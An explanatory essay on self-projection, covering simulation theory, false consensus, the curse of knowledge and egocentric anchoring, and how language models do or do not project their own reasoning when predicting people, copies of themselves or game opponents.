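# When AI systems assume that other minds reason the way they do

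## How people use their own minds to predict others

People often predict what someone else will think, choose or understand by consulting their own minds. For example, a programmer writing installation instructions for a beginner starts by telling the reader to clone the repository and run the setup script. The programmer rereads this and finds it clear, but the beginner doesn't know what a repository is or where to type such a command. The programmer knows that beginners know less, and may even have cut some jargon, but still judged the instructions by a personal sense of clarity that years of practice have changed.

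AI systems that write instructions, grade answers or cooperate with a partner also have to predict other minds, and they may make similar mistakes. Philosophers and psychologists had already spent decades studying how people predict each other, and most of the useful concepts come from their work.

### Simulation and theory

Philosophers of mind use "mindreading" to mean the everyday ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. They have two classic accounts of how people do this.

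Simulation theory holds that people predict others' decisions by using their own decision-making process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to know an opponent's next move. The player imagines being in the opponent's position, with the opponent's goals and beliefs about the board, and makes a pretend decision using the same process that normally picks the player's own moves. The player then attributes that decision to the opponent. On this view, people don't need to store much general information about how others think and behave. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed the modern version of the theory in separate articles in 1986.

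They were arguing against the second account, called theory-theory. It holds that people have a tacit psychological theory, made up of generalisations about how beliefs, desires and circumstances lead to action, and apply it to others. The chess player would then predict the move from what she knows about chess players in general, or about this one, without having to play the position herself.

The two methods should produce different mistakes. A simulator may fail to replace their own beliefs with the other person's. For example, a player who has already spotted a trap may find it hard to imagine how the board looks to someone who hasn't. Even with the right beliefs, the simulator still reasons in their own way, so a cautious player who simulates a reckless one may predict a cautious move. A theorist goes wrong when the theory is false or incomplete, and those errors need not reflect how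 the theorist thinks. But someone could build a theory of people mostly from their own case, and its errors would then look just like a simulator's.

Simulation theorists disagree about what counts as simulation. Susan Hurley argued that the defining feature is reuse, meaning that the predictor runs the same mechanism that produces the state being predicted. Suppose Lisa is looking at a banana. One person uses their visual system to picture what she sees, while another works out the same image from detailed knowledge of how vision works. Only the first is simulating in Hurley's sense, although an observer could not tell the two apart from their results alone. Alvin Goldman replied that reuse is not enough, since someone who uses their visual system to picture the Golden Gate Bridge is not simulating Lisa's experience of a banana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a definition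 that requires both reuse and resemblance.

The dispute between the two accounts remains unresolved. One critique, *Folk Psychology* (2011), found none of Gordon's and Goldman's arguments convincing and judged simulation theory very implausible on the evidence then available. The psychologist Josef Perner first opposed the theory but later defended a hybrid of the two accounts. Researchers can measure how strongly people's predictions about others are biased towards their own perspective without settling which process causes the bias.

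### False consensus

The standard measurement comes from Ross, Greene and House, in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). They gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories ending in a choice, such as whether to let a supermarket use a candid interview in a television commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option and then stated their own choice. A later study used a real choice. It asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Each student decided privately whether to do it, then estimated what others would do.

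| Choice | Share who made it | Average estimate by those who made it | Average estimate by those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the supermarket's release | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| Pay a speeding fine by mail, not contest it | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% |
| Wear the sandwich board (real request) | 60% | 62.2% | 33.0% |

In every row, people who made a choice thought it was more common than people who did not. This gap between the last two columns is what Ross and colleagues meant by false consensus, which is different from overestimating how common one's own choice is. Students who preferred to write alone, for example, underestimated how many others shared their preference. Those who agreed to wear the board estimated their peers' choices almost exactly, while those who refused were off by 27 points.

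The effect also appeared well beyond these choices. In another of the studies, 80 students categorized themselves by traits, habits and expectations and estimated how many college students fell into each category. On 32 of 34 items, students who placed themselves in a category gave higher estimates for it than other students did, though many of the differences were small. The differences were large for political expectations and close to zero for everyday activities such as playing tennis.

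People also read more into choices that differ from their own. Students who refused to wear the sandwich board drew stronger conclusions about the character of someone who had worn it than about someone who had also refused (139.7 against 106.8, summed across eight traits). Students who had agreed to wear it drew about equally strong conclusions about both. So people who project may misjudge how many others share their choice, and then see those who chose differently as odd.

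The basic false consensus finding has held up in replication. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published findings with large international samples, and only 15 came out statistically significant in the original direction. FORRT's replication record for *The "false consensus effect"* lists false consensus among the successes.

The design cannot show that a person's choice causes their estimate of what others would do, because the students chose for themselves whether to wear the board. A student with outgoing friends might agree to wear it, and expect others to agree, because of those friends. It is also arguably rational, at least up to a point, to treat one's own choice as evidence about others.

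### The curse of knowledge

Knowledge makes for a cleaner test than preferences because experimenters can assign it more easily. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) gave 51 business students investment reports on eight real companies, with earnings up to 1979, and asked them to predict earnings per share for 1980. Other students then received the same reports plus the true 1980 earnings, and earned money for guessing close to the first group's average prediction. They would have done better to ignore the true earnings, but their guesses shifted towards them.

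Probability theory gives a definite right answer here. If one forecaster knows everything another knows and more besides, the better-informed forecaster should predict the other's forecast as though the extra information did not exist. Camerer and colleagues measured departures from this rule with a single weight, *w*:

*guess about the other's estimate = w × (own informed estimate) + (1 − w) × (the other's actual estimate)*

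A guesser with *w* = 0 sets the extra knowledge aside completely, and one with *w* = 1 acts as if everybody had it. Suppose the uninformed students predicted $3.00 on average and the company earned $4.00. An informed student who guesses that their average was $3.40 has a *w* of 0.4.

The researchers found values between the two extremes. As a check, they also asked 31 students who had not seen the 1980 figures to guess the first group's average. These guesses scattered around the average with no bias in either direction, so the bias among those who had seen the figures came from that extra knowledge and not from a general difficulty in guessing what other students think.

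Telling people the correct answer after each guess did not reduce the bias, but trading in a market did. Two groups of nine informed students traded assets that paid out the uninformed group's average prediction, so a biased valuation could cost them money. The bias in their judgments was about half that of individuals working alone. Less biased traders made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers, which may be how the others picked up the correction. The reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies, and some bias remained after trading. Camerer and colleagues conclude that the curse makes it hard for experts to pass on what they know and to see how much they need to pass on, which fits the case of the programmer's instructions well.

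In a well-known study for her Stanford doctorate, completed in 1990, Elizabeth Newton asked some participants to tap out the rhythm of a familiar song and others to name the song from the taps. According to Stanford Magazine's *Getting Attention*, the tappers expected listeners to succeed half the time. The listeners named 3 songs out of 120. They had only the taps to go on, without the melody that the tappers heard in their heads.

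Newton never published the study, but *Auditory hindsight bias* (Bernstein, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar one. The researchers muffled recordings of common words until few people could recognise them. Participants who had already heard the clear word estimated that 54% of their peers would identify the muffled version without that help. The actual figure was 19%. For whole sentences, the estimate was 57% and the actual figure was 5.5%. To rule out the possibility that people simply say "about half" when they have no idea, the researchers made the words easier to recognise. Listeners then identified 49% of them, and the estimates rose to 78%.

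In one version, Bernstein and colleagues explained the bias to participants beforehand and asked them to avoid it. The participants still estimated 48%, when the true rate was 9%. The warning clearly did not fix the problem, though only seven people made estimates in that version, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

In experiments reported in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), speakers tried to convey one meaning of an ambiguous sentence and overestimated how often their listener had understood. Overhearers who knew the intended meaning did not systematically make that error, so the speakers' overestimation seems to come partly from producing the message themselves, not only from knowing what it meant.

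### Adjusting too little

*Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) proposes that people who know that others differ from them do correct for the difference, but stop too soon. In this account, a person starts from their own view and adjusts it step by step, stopping as soon as they reach a plausible guess about the other person.

To test this, the researchers wrote stories about a man called Tom who leaves ambiguous messages on a friend's answering machine. In one, Tom says that his friend has to see a certain comedian to believe how hilarious he is. Participants knew whether Tom had loved or hated the show, but the friend did not. On a scale from −1 (sincere) to +1 (sarcastic), participants who judged what Tom meant gave average scores of 0.61 after bad experiences and −0.52 after good ones. Participants who judged how the friend would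 take the message gave average scores of 0.34 and −0.27. The gap between the two cases was about half as large, but it remained even though the friend had no way to tell them apart.

If adjustment takes effort, people should adjust less when they are hurried. With three seconds to answer, participants expected the friend to hear sarcasm 66% of the time when they knew Tom was being sarcastic and 28% when they knew he was sincere. When Epley and colleagues told people to take their time, those figures were 50% and 45%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Hurried participants also took longer to answer that the friend would disagree with them (1,013 milliseconds) than that he would agree (820 milliseconds).

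Financial incentives also reduced the bias. People who tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, estimated that 65% of uninformed tasters could tell them apart. The true rate was 50%, the same as chance. When people had a chance to win a $50 gift certificate for the best estimate, the average fell to 54%. This result is compatible with the earnings experiment, even though Camerer and colleagues concluded from that experiment that incentives do not reduce the curse of knowledge. They paid all their participants, so they had no unpaid group for comparison. Some bias remained despite the small payments, but the payments may still have reduced it.

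In the last experiment, some participants estimated what percentage of readers would take one of Tom's messages as sincere, while others gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible. After a bad experience, the plausible range ran from 59% to 73%, and the average estimate was 61%. After a good one, the range ran from 64% to 78%, and the average estimate was 78%. In both cases, people stopped at or near the edge of the range closest to their own view. If they had blended their own view with the other person's in fixed proportions, their answers should have been nearer the middle. So *w* is a handy measure of the bias's size, but probably a poor description of how people arrive at it.

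Online, especially in communities that discuss AI safety, people often call this family of errors the "typical mind fallacy". Elo, Vladimir_Nesov and Ruby define it in the wiki entry *Typical Mind Fallacy* as modelling other people's minds as exactly the same as one's own. This is a stronger error than the experiments found, since hardly anyone in them assumed other minds were identical to their own. Participants allowed for a difference but underestimated it. The entry also describes the opposite error, the "atypical mind fallacy", which is believing that nobody else thinks as one does.

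### Language models and how developers train them

A language model is a program that computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. To write, it picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats. It computes these probabilities with a neural network, a very large set of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers.

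Developers set those numbers in two broad stages. In the first, called pretraining, they run the network on a huge amount of text from web pages, books and computer code. At each position the network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the real continuation. The people who wrote this text knew and wanted very different things, so a network can only predict it well by capturing a lot about how different kinds of people write and reason.

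After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it in a second stage, first on examples of good answers and then on feedback. The feedback may come from human raters who pick the better of two answers, from an automatic check such as whether code runs, or from another language model. This training makes the favoured kinds of answer more probable and produces an assistant with a fairly stable style, approach to problems and judgement of what is good. The finished model has statistical knowledge about many kinds of people, which is roughly what theory-theory requires. It also has dispositions of its own, which it could use in place of those people's to predict what they would do, as a simulator would.

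Much of the training on feedback uses reinforcement learning, a general method older than language models. A system, usually called an agent, takes an action in an environment and receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions with high rewards more likely. The agent improves by trial and error, so nobody has to show it the right action. An assistant's action is an answer, and the reward is the answer's score. In a game, the actions are moves and the reward may come only with a win. If the game has other players, the agent learns whatever works with the ones it meets in training.

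## A definition of self-projection and how to test for it

Suppose that one mind, A, has to estimate how another mind, B, will respond to something, such as what score B will give an essay. A can use its own response to the essay, and it can use evidence about B, such as B's past scores or general facts about people like B. A simple formula combines the two:

*estimate = w × (A's own response) + (1 − w) × (evidence about B)*

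When *w* = 0, A ignores its own response, and when *w* = 1, A assumes that B will respond exactly as A does. Self-projection means using one's own knowledge, reasoning or taste to estimate another's without correcting enough for the differences. A is projecting when *w* is higher than A's similarity to B justifies.

Camerer and colleagues used nearly the same formula for the curse of knowledge, but with B's actual estimate in place of the evidence about B. That made sense in their experiment because the informed students could in principle have worked out the uninformed students' answer. Usually A's evidence about B is incomplete or misleading, so A can be wrong about B without projecting.

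Suppose an experienced programmer has to predict how clear a beginner will find some instructions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The programmer would rate them 90, the beginner's ratings of similar instructions suggest 45, and the beginner would actually rate them 40. If *w*, the weight on the programmer's own rating, is 0.5, the programmer predicts 67.5, which is 27.5 points too high. Relying only on the beginner's ratings of similar instructions, the programmer would have predicted 45, which is still 5 points too high. The other 22.5 points of error come from the weight on the programmer's own rating.

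*The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026), a formal account of how people infer what others believe, uses "self-projection" differently, to mean the step in which a person estimates how their own beliefs look to someone else. A poker player does this when she wonders whether her opponent thinks she is bluffing. It is a normal part of reasoning about others, and people may do it well or badly.

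### The own-state test

A single estimate is not enough to determine *w*. The programmer who predicted 67.5 might have given equal weight to a personal rating of 90 and to evidence of 45. But another programmer could have made the same prediction by ignoring their own rating and having too high an opinion of beginners.

Comparing the estimate with B's true response does not fully solve this. Camerer and colleagues calculated *w* by dividing the error in a guess by the distance between the guesser's own informed estimate and the other group's actual estimate. In the programmer's case this gives 27.5 ÷ 50, or 0.55, which is too high because it counts the 5 points of misleading evidence as projection.

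A better method, the own-state test, is to change what A knows or prefers, keep B fixed, and see whether A's prediction about B changes. Suppose someone shows the programmer a technical flaw that no beginner would notice, and the programmer's own rating drops from 90 to 70. The new prediction is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 45 = 57.5, down from 67.5. A 20-point drop in the programmer's own rating has lowered the prediction by 10 points, so *w* is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. The evidence about the beginner is the same in both predictions and cancels out, so the tester doesn't need to know what it was.

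The change must affect only A. If the programmer instead learned that a download link was broken, the beginner would run into the same broken link, and the programmer should lower both ratings. The test also assumes that *w* stays the same when A's own response changes. It may not for people who adjust in steps and stop at the first plausible answer, as Epley and colleagues found, so large and small changes could give different values of *w*.

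Even a clean result shows only how much A relies on its own state to predict B. Whether A relies on it too much depends on what the state is. If A knows a fact that B certainly doesn't, that knowledge should not affect the prediction at all. Some effect may be reasonable when the state is a taste or an opinion, because A's tastes can be evidence about B's.

Most studies of false consensus did not run this test. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, pointed out that nearly all the evidence was correlational, so people might adopt a view because they think it is common. They proposed recording people's own answers and their estimates of other people's answers, then changing one and measuring both again. If people project, changing their answers should change their estimates, but changing their estimates should not change their answers. They cited one study of kidney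 patients that came closer. Patients whose transplants had worked gave higher estimates of the general success rate than patients whose transplants had failed or who were still waiting. The patients hadn't chosen their outcomes, but each outcome was itself evidence about the success rate.

This problem is worse in games, because a player's belief about the others can justify the player's own choice. For example, someone may cooperate because they expect everyone else to. *Isn't everyone like me?*, which looks for projection in strategic games, does not count a match between belief and choice as evidence of projection when the belief could justify the choice.

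The test is easier to run on language models than on people. An experimenter can give a model a fact in one run and leave it out of the next, keeping every other word the same. Christian and Mazor (2026) point out in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that this can show how a piece of information affects a single decision, which is not possible with a person.

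### When projection is rational

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that the false consensus effect may not be false. Krueger and Clement explain his argument with an urn of 100 chips, each red or blue, where every possible mix is equally likely. Before anyone draws a chip, the best estimate is that half are blue. Someone then draws a blue one. That was more likely to happen with a mostly blue urn than with a mostly red one, so the mostly blue mixes become more probable, and an all-red urn becomes impossible. Averaged over the revised probabilities, the expected share of blue chips is about 67%. More generally, after *n* draws of which *k* were blue, the expected share is

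*(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)*

With one blue chip from one draw, this gives 2/3.

A person's own choice can serve as that first chip. A student who knows nothing about what others would do should expect two thirds of them to agree to wear a sandwich board around campus if he would agree himself, and one third if he would refuse. The average estimates in the experiment by Ross, Greene and House were close to these figures, so by this reasoning the students made no error. Dawes (1999) complained that psychologists call this kind of inference a false consensus effect only when the single observation is of oneself.

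But a person's own choice should count for much less once they know what others chose. Someone who has observed 97 other people has 98 cases including their own, so *n* + 2 is 100 and each case carries 1/100 of the weight. If 60 of the 97 agreed to wear the board, a person who would also agree should estimate 62%, and a person who would refuse should estimate 61%. If one's own choice counts as 100% or 0%, the warranted *w* has fallen from 1/3 to 1/100. The starting value of 1/3 assumes that every possible share of people agreeing is equally likely beforehand, so someone who already knows a lot about students should begin with a lower weight.

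Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested how much weight people should give their own attitudes when predicting someone else's. Participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average student at their graduate school, or their own spouse. Overall, 65% of them would have been more accurate had they relied more on their own attitudes. The share who projected too much was 63% among those predicting consumers, 16% for fellow students and 24% for spouses. People seemed to have trouble finding other useful information about their targets and using it consistently. A high *w* can therefore be the best available strategy for someone who uses other evidence badly.

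Krueger and Clement agreed that some projection is justified, but argued that people do not project by reasoning statistically. If they did, they would rely on themselves less as they learned more about others. In one experiment, 97 students said whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", learned how one other student, supposedly picked at random, had answered, and estimated how common agreement was. Statistically, the two answers should count equally. But students who agreed with the statement themselves gave estimates about 21 points higher, while learning that the other student agreed raised estimates by only about 10.

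In another experiment, 222 students estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sandwich board in the original study. Before hearing about anyone's choice, the students who would have agreed gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would have refused, which is less than the 33 points that Dawes's reasoning allows. The students then read about one, then three, then 20 participants, all of whom had agreed. After 20, the gap should have shrunk to about 4 points, but it was still 15.

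The same paper contains some of the best evidence for Dawes's side. When 122 students estimated how many people would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality test, they overestimated agreement more for the statements they agreed with themselves. Explaining this bias to them did not reduce it, nor did showing them the true figure after each estimate. The students projected too much, but projection was also the only reason their estimates tracked the true figures, even weakly. When Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers, the correlation between estimated and actual agreement fell from 0.07 to 0.01.

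It is less clear that they gave themselves too much weight. Another group of students estimated the share of blue chips in an urn, and after 20 blue draws in a row they put it at only 84%, whereas the formula gives 95%. People may simply make too little use of data, whether about chips or other people.

Engelmann and Strobel (2012), in *Deconstruction and reconstruction of an anomaly*, support this reading. Students in groups of four chose whether to run a lottery, then estimated how many of the 12 students in the other groups had chosen to run one, with a 15-euro reward for an exact answer. Students who saw how many people in their own group had chosen the lottery gave their own choice less weight than the others' choices, the opposite of projection. Other students saw only their own payout, and their estimates leaned towards their own choice, although they could have worked out from the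 payout what the rest of the group had chosen. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that people fail to use information that takes some effort to retrieve, and are not especially egocentric.

Under both explanations *w* is too high, so both fit the definition of self-projection. The own-state test measures only the final weight. To distinguish them, an experimenter would also have to vary how easily A can access the evidence about B, as Engelmann and Strobel did.

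### An agent paired with its exact copy

If an agent has to predict a partner that is its exact copy, running the same program on the same information and with the same random numbers, the partner will do whatever the agent would do. An agent with *w* = 1 is then right every time, however strange its reasoning, and giving weight to other evidence could only make it less accurate. Projection causes no error here because the likeness justifies full weight.

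An agent can use its own response to predict what its copy will do, until it reads a note that the copy hasn't seen. The two still reason in the same way, but the agent now has to work out what it would have done without the note. If it uses its current response instead, it projects its own knowledge onto the copy.

Christian and Mazor tested something very close to this in two language models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked each model to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, based on descriptions that mentioned the person's race and gender. They then gave the same model the same case with those details removed, which showed what a copy without the information would decide. They also asked each model to estimate what it would have decided without those details.

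The estimates were further from the copy's answers than the models' ordinary answers were. They would have matched the ordinary answers under full projection, or the copy's answers if the models had predicted the copy correctly. The average distance from the copy's answers, measured in log odds of answering yes, rose from 3.85 to 9.24 for GPT-4.1 and from 1.34 to 5.46 for Qwen. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 normally favoured male applicants but turned against them when asked to estimate its decision without the information. No *w* between 0 and 1 can produce that reversal, which looks more like overcorrection than projection.

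Another mistake in the same study does look like projection. Christian and Mazor let the models send questions to fresh copies of themselves. Sometimes a model sent the background to a case but left out the question, apparently assuming that the copy had seen the whole conversation.

A language model might not use its own response as a guide even when predicting an exact copy of itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would do things such as give in to pushback, then measured how often they did. When the models saw the exact test items, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.24. When they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, their answers predicted their own behaviour just as well (0.28). The models seem to have answered from a general theory of AI assistants. A model that does this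 could mispredict its exact copy because it projects too little.

### Failures that look like self-projection

Several other failures can produce a judgement or action that stays close to A's own view. They differ from projection in what A believes about B, or in whether A has any belief about B.

**Favouring oneself.** A novelist on a prize jury may vote for her own book while knowing that the other jurors will hate it. She favours herself, but her prediction about the others is correct.

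Language-model judges, which developers use to score answers in place of human raters, are harder to classify. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model in a panel favoured its own answers to medical questions. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Neither the quality of the answers nor explicit knowledge of who wrote them explained this. A judge might still recognise and favour its own style, or it might have the same preferences when judging as when writing. Only the second could be projection, and only if the judge uses its own preferences to estimate what someone else, such as a doctor, would prefer. Researchers could test this by changing the judge's preferences and checking whether its predictions of doctors' ratings change too.

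If a model can't solve a maths problem, it may also lack the skill to recognise that its own answer is wrong. Its vote for that answer looks like self-preference, but it might have voted for a wrong answer from any source.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 33.5%, and other models' wrong answers about 8 points more. Across repeats of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. Swapping the answer's author avoids a problem with using the own-state test here. Teaching the judge the correct answer would change both its own response and its ability to judge,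 so the result could be misleading.

Two models trained on similar data may give the same answers, so either could predict the other well from its own response, even when both are wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Suppose model A expects model B to make the same mistake A makes, and B does. A's high *w* may have been justified. An experimenter can test this by telling A, but not B, the right answer. A should still expect B to make the mistake. If A instead expects B to answer correctly, A was projecting all along, and the similarity between the models had hidden it.

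An agent can appear to project when it has only met partners who behave as it does. A driver who has never left Britain may expect oncoming cars in France to keep left. The driver also keeps left, so this looks like projection. But a passenger who has never driven would expect the same thing, because both have only seen cars that keep left. Their expectation could come entirely from this unrepresentative evidence, in which case *w* would be zero.

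The two explanations are much harder to separate in an AI agent that has trained only with copies of itself. Its partners always behaved as it did, so its evidence about partners has always matched its own habits. An experimenter could train a new habit into the agent without letting it see a partner with that habit, then check whether it expects the habit from others. Some agents may have no expectation to measure, because they have learned only which moves bring a reward.

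**Using knowledge the other person lacks.** A model may know that someone lacks a fact and still let that fact slip into what it writes. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested this with characters in scenes from games. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said, and the model has to reply as the character. Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and its location.

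This is an own-state test because the model's knowledge changes while the character's stays the same. When characters couldn't understand the speech, replies from 11 open-weight models, whose trained numbers are public, mentioned the hidden fact 67 percentage points more often than the fact from the twin scene. Yet when Zhang asked directly whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes, and in those scenes they mentioned the hidden fact just as often.

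The models projected if the reply counts as their estimate of what the character would say, but not if the estimate is their direct answer about what the character understood. There is some reason to prefer the first reading, because the whole task is to predict what the character would say. But a fact can also leak into a model's writing when there is no other mind to predict. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman (2026) gave models a secret word and told them to write a story without revealing it. The word never appeared, but it influenced the topics and imagery so much that a second model, choosing between two candidates, could identify the secret up to 79% of the time. A leaked fact alone is therefore weak evidence of projection. The evidence would be stronger if a model's answer to what the character knows changed with the hidden fact.

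## Language models that expect people to be more rational than they are

The simplest way to study a language model's assumptions about other people is to ask it to predict what they will do. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) does this with choices between gambles. Suppose someone can take $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The risky option's expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs each multiplied by its probability, is $50. Someone who always maximises expected value takes the risky option, but a cautious person may prefer the certain $40.

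Liu and colleagues used 9,831 problems of this kind from choices13k, a dataset that records how often people picked each option. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. Each model predicted what a participant would choose in one task, and simulated a participant by making the choice itself in another. The simulated choice comes closest in the study to the model's own response, though a model playing a participant may not choose as it would for itself.

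When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, but at only 0.61 with what people chose. People's choices correlated with expected value at just 0.48. GPT-4o's simulated choices correlated with expected value at 0.90, nearly as strongly as its predictions. The pattern was weaker in less capable models. The correlation between predictions and expected value was 0.57 for the smaller Llama model and 0.80 for the larger one.

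Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated only 0.28 with expected value and 0.48 with people's choices. So reasoning made the predictions more accurate, but also too rational. GPT-4o may have worked out the better gamble and then failed to set that answer aside, as the informed students did in the earnings experiment by Camerer and colleagues. Or it may have used a mistaken theory of how people choose, both to predict participants and to simulate one.

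Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. The models saw 47 choices someone had made between sets of candies and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular candy. For example, taking that candy over two others suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated at 0.97 with the ranking people gave in an earlier experiment. People's rankings closely matched a formula that assumes the chooser is rational. So people also treat others as rational when interpreting their choices, even though people often choose irrationally.

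### Guessing a fraction of the average

In another well-studied game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Economists call it the beauty contest. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. But if they have all worked that out and pick 33, the best guess is 22, and if they have worked that out too, it is 15. After *k* steps the guess is

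*50 × (2/3)ᵏ*

A player who stops after *k* steps is called a "level-*k*" player. With unlimited steps, the guess reaches 0. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own number.

Real players stop reasoning much earlier. In an experiment that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, students picked 37 on average, so the winning number was about 24, and a player who chose 0, the perfectly rational answer, would have lost. To win, a player has to predict how far the others will reason.

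In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five language models play 16 versions of the game from five earlier studies, asking each model 50 times per version. The prompt described the opponents, for example as economics students or the audience at a game theory conference. The table shows the average guesses in the four 18-player versions for which exact human averages are available. The winning number is the human average multiplied by the fraction in the rules.

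| Opponents and fraction | People's average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students of various subjects, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
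| Game theory audience, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

The models guessed lower than people in 18 of these 20 cases. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to expect more sophisticated opponents than human players do. But the average human guess is too high to win, so a model can guess lower than people without overestimating them. In nine of the 20 cases, the model's average guess was above the winning number, which suggests that it expected its opponents to reason less well than they did. Only Llama guessed too low in all four versions. The evidence that models assume people are rational is much weaker here than in the gambles.

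All five models changed their guesses depending on the opponents described in the prompt. When the fraction was one half, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4's guesses averaged 5.4 against people who score well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, and 21.0 against people who score badly. These changes aren't clear evidence against projection, because the prompt also told the model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. Every change to the opponents also changed the description of the model, so we can't tell from the guesses which description it relied on.

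Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, left that instruction out and asked 28 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play the two-thirds game against humans, against other AI models, and against "AI models like you". For 21 of the models, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. A model that assumed everybody reasons as it does would have made the same guess each time. A guess of 20 is good against people, as it is very close to the winning number among economics students.

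Kim interprets the difference as self-awareness, but the models may instead have learned a stereotype that AI is rational, which people also seem to hold. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player version of the game. They guessed 29 on average against each other but 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, although both chatbots had picked 50.

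Three of the older or smaller models in Kim's study each gave the same typical guess against every opponent: 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 33 for Claude 3 Haiku and 22 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They may have been projecting their own reasoning onto their opponents, or repeating a stock answer without considering them.

In the two-player version, players don't need to predict what their opponent will pick. The lower number always wins, because two-thirds of the average is closer to it. If the players pick 30 and 60, for example, the average is 45 and the target is 30. Picking 0 can therefore tie but never lose. Alekseenko and colleagues collected 500 answers to two-player versions, and none contained this argument. In one answer, GPT-4o mini instead estimated what a beginner would probably pick and chose 22. People often miss the argument too. In the original experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of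 a conference audience chose 0.

### Do models reason to a fixed depth?

Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that a model recalls a depth of reasoning that its training linked to that type of game and keeps to it, rather than working out how deeply its opponents reason. Teo tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. Guesses in the beauty contest mostly fell as the models got larger, but the largest model picked 44.4 at every randomness setting.

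The better evidence comes from a repeated game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses. Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose on average, and the largest model kept contributing even when told that the round was the last. A model like this may have no estimate of its partners at all, though it might look as if it were projecting because its play doesn't change with its partners.

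More capable models can adapt to how others reason. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 played a disguised form of rock-paper-scissors against three algorithms that reasoned to different depths. It adjusted its own depth to each opponent and outperformed human players.

### An early test of false consensus

*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) looked directly for false consensus in language models. The researchers gave the four stories from Ross, Greene and House to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 and Mixtral, and each model played 40 fictional students. The models' choices hardly varied. For example, GPT-4 chose to write the term paper alone all 40 times, which left no second group to compare. The researchers therefore told each model which option it had chosen.

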